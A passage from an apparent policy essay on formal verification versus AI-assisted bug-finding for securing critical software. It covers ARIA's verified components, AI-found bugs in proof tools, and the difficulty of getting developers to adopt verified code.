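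Automated bug-finding also covers far more code in less time than formal verification. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems had 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in 53 software projects, according to Georgia Tech. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) recommends that experts meet in cycles of four to six weeks and write guidance for infrastructure operators on using such tools. An ARIA project, by comparison, takes 10 to 15 months and may cover only a handful of components.

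Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, gives the best reply to this, though she directs ARIA's program and so is not neutral. She supports finding and fixing bugs, but notes that better tools help attackers about as much as defenders. Defenders must also distribute each repair to systems that may be old or unable to stop running, and attackers can exploit the bug in the meantime. Each repair removes only one of an unknown number of bugs, while a proof can rule out a whole class. Ammann concedes that writing the right specification for a real system is still hard.

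Her argument applies best to components that an attacker is certain to encounter. Testing and AI-assisted repair are clearly better value today for the millions of lines in a framework, but proving a limiter with a one-line specification correct may well be cheaper than testing it repeatedly for years. ARIA combines proof and testing by paying a red team to attack every verified component, because a proof cannot reveal a missing requirement.

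Proof tools have bugs, and AI is good at finding them. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that its author used an advanced AI model to examine five tools (Z3, Rocq, Kani, Verus and ACL2). In every tool except ACL2, the model found confirmed bugs that could make the tool accept something false. The post proposes paying rewards for such bugs, and ARIA is willing to fund a verified proof checker.

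Finally, developers dislike code they cannot freely change. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but most developers kept using the unverified OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes this partly to miTLS's interface, which is so different from OpenSSL's that applications would have to be rewritten. Even Firefox's adoption of HACL* met resistance because the generated code did not follow the project's usual style. AI companies have more reason than most to object, since they constantly change their inference software to save money on GPUs.

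Developers can have AI repair the proofs whenever the code changes, which is becoming affordable. A simpler approach is to put the verified component where developers rarely need to change it. Engineers can rewrite an inference server every week without changing the limiter in front of it, because the limiter only handles packets. A verified safetensors parser can replace the existing one behind the same function call. Key services and sandboxes are a little more likely to need changes, since new chips and new kinds of agents will bring new requirements, and their developers should expect to revise the specification as well as the proof.
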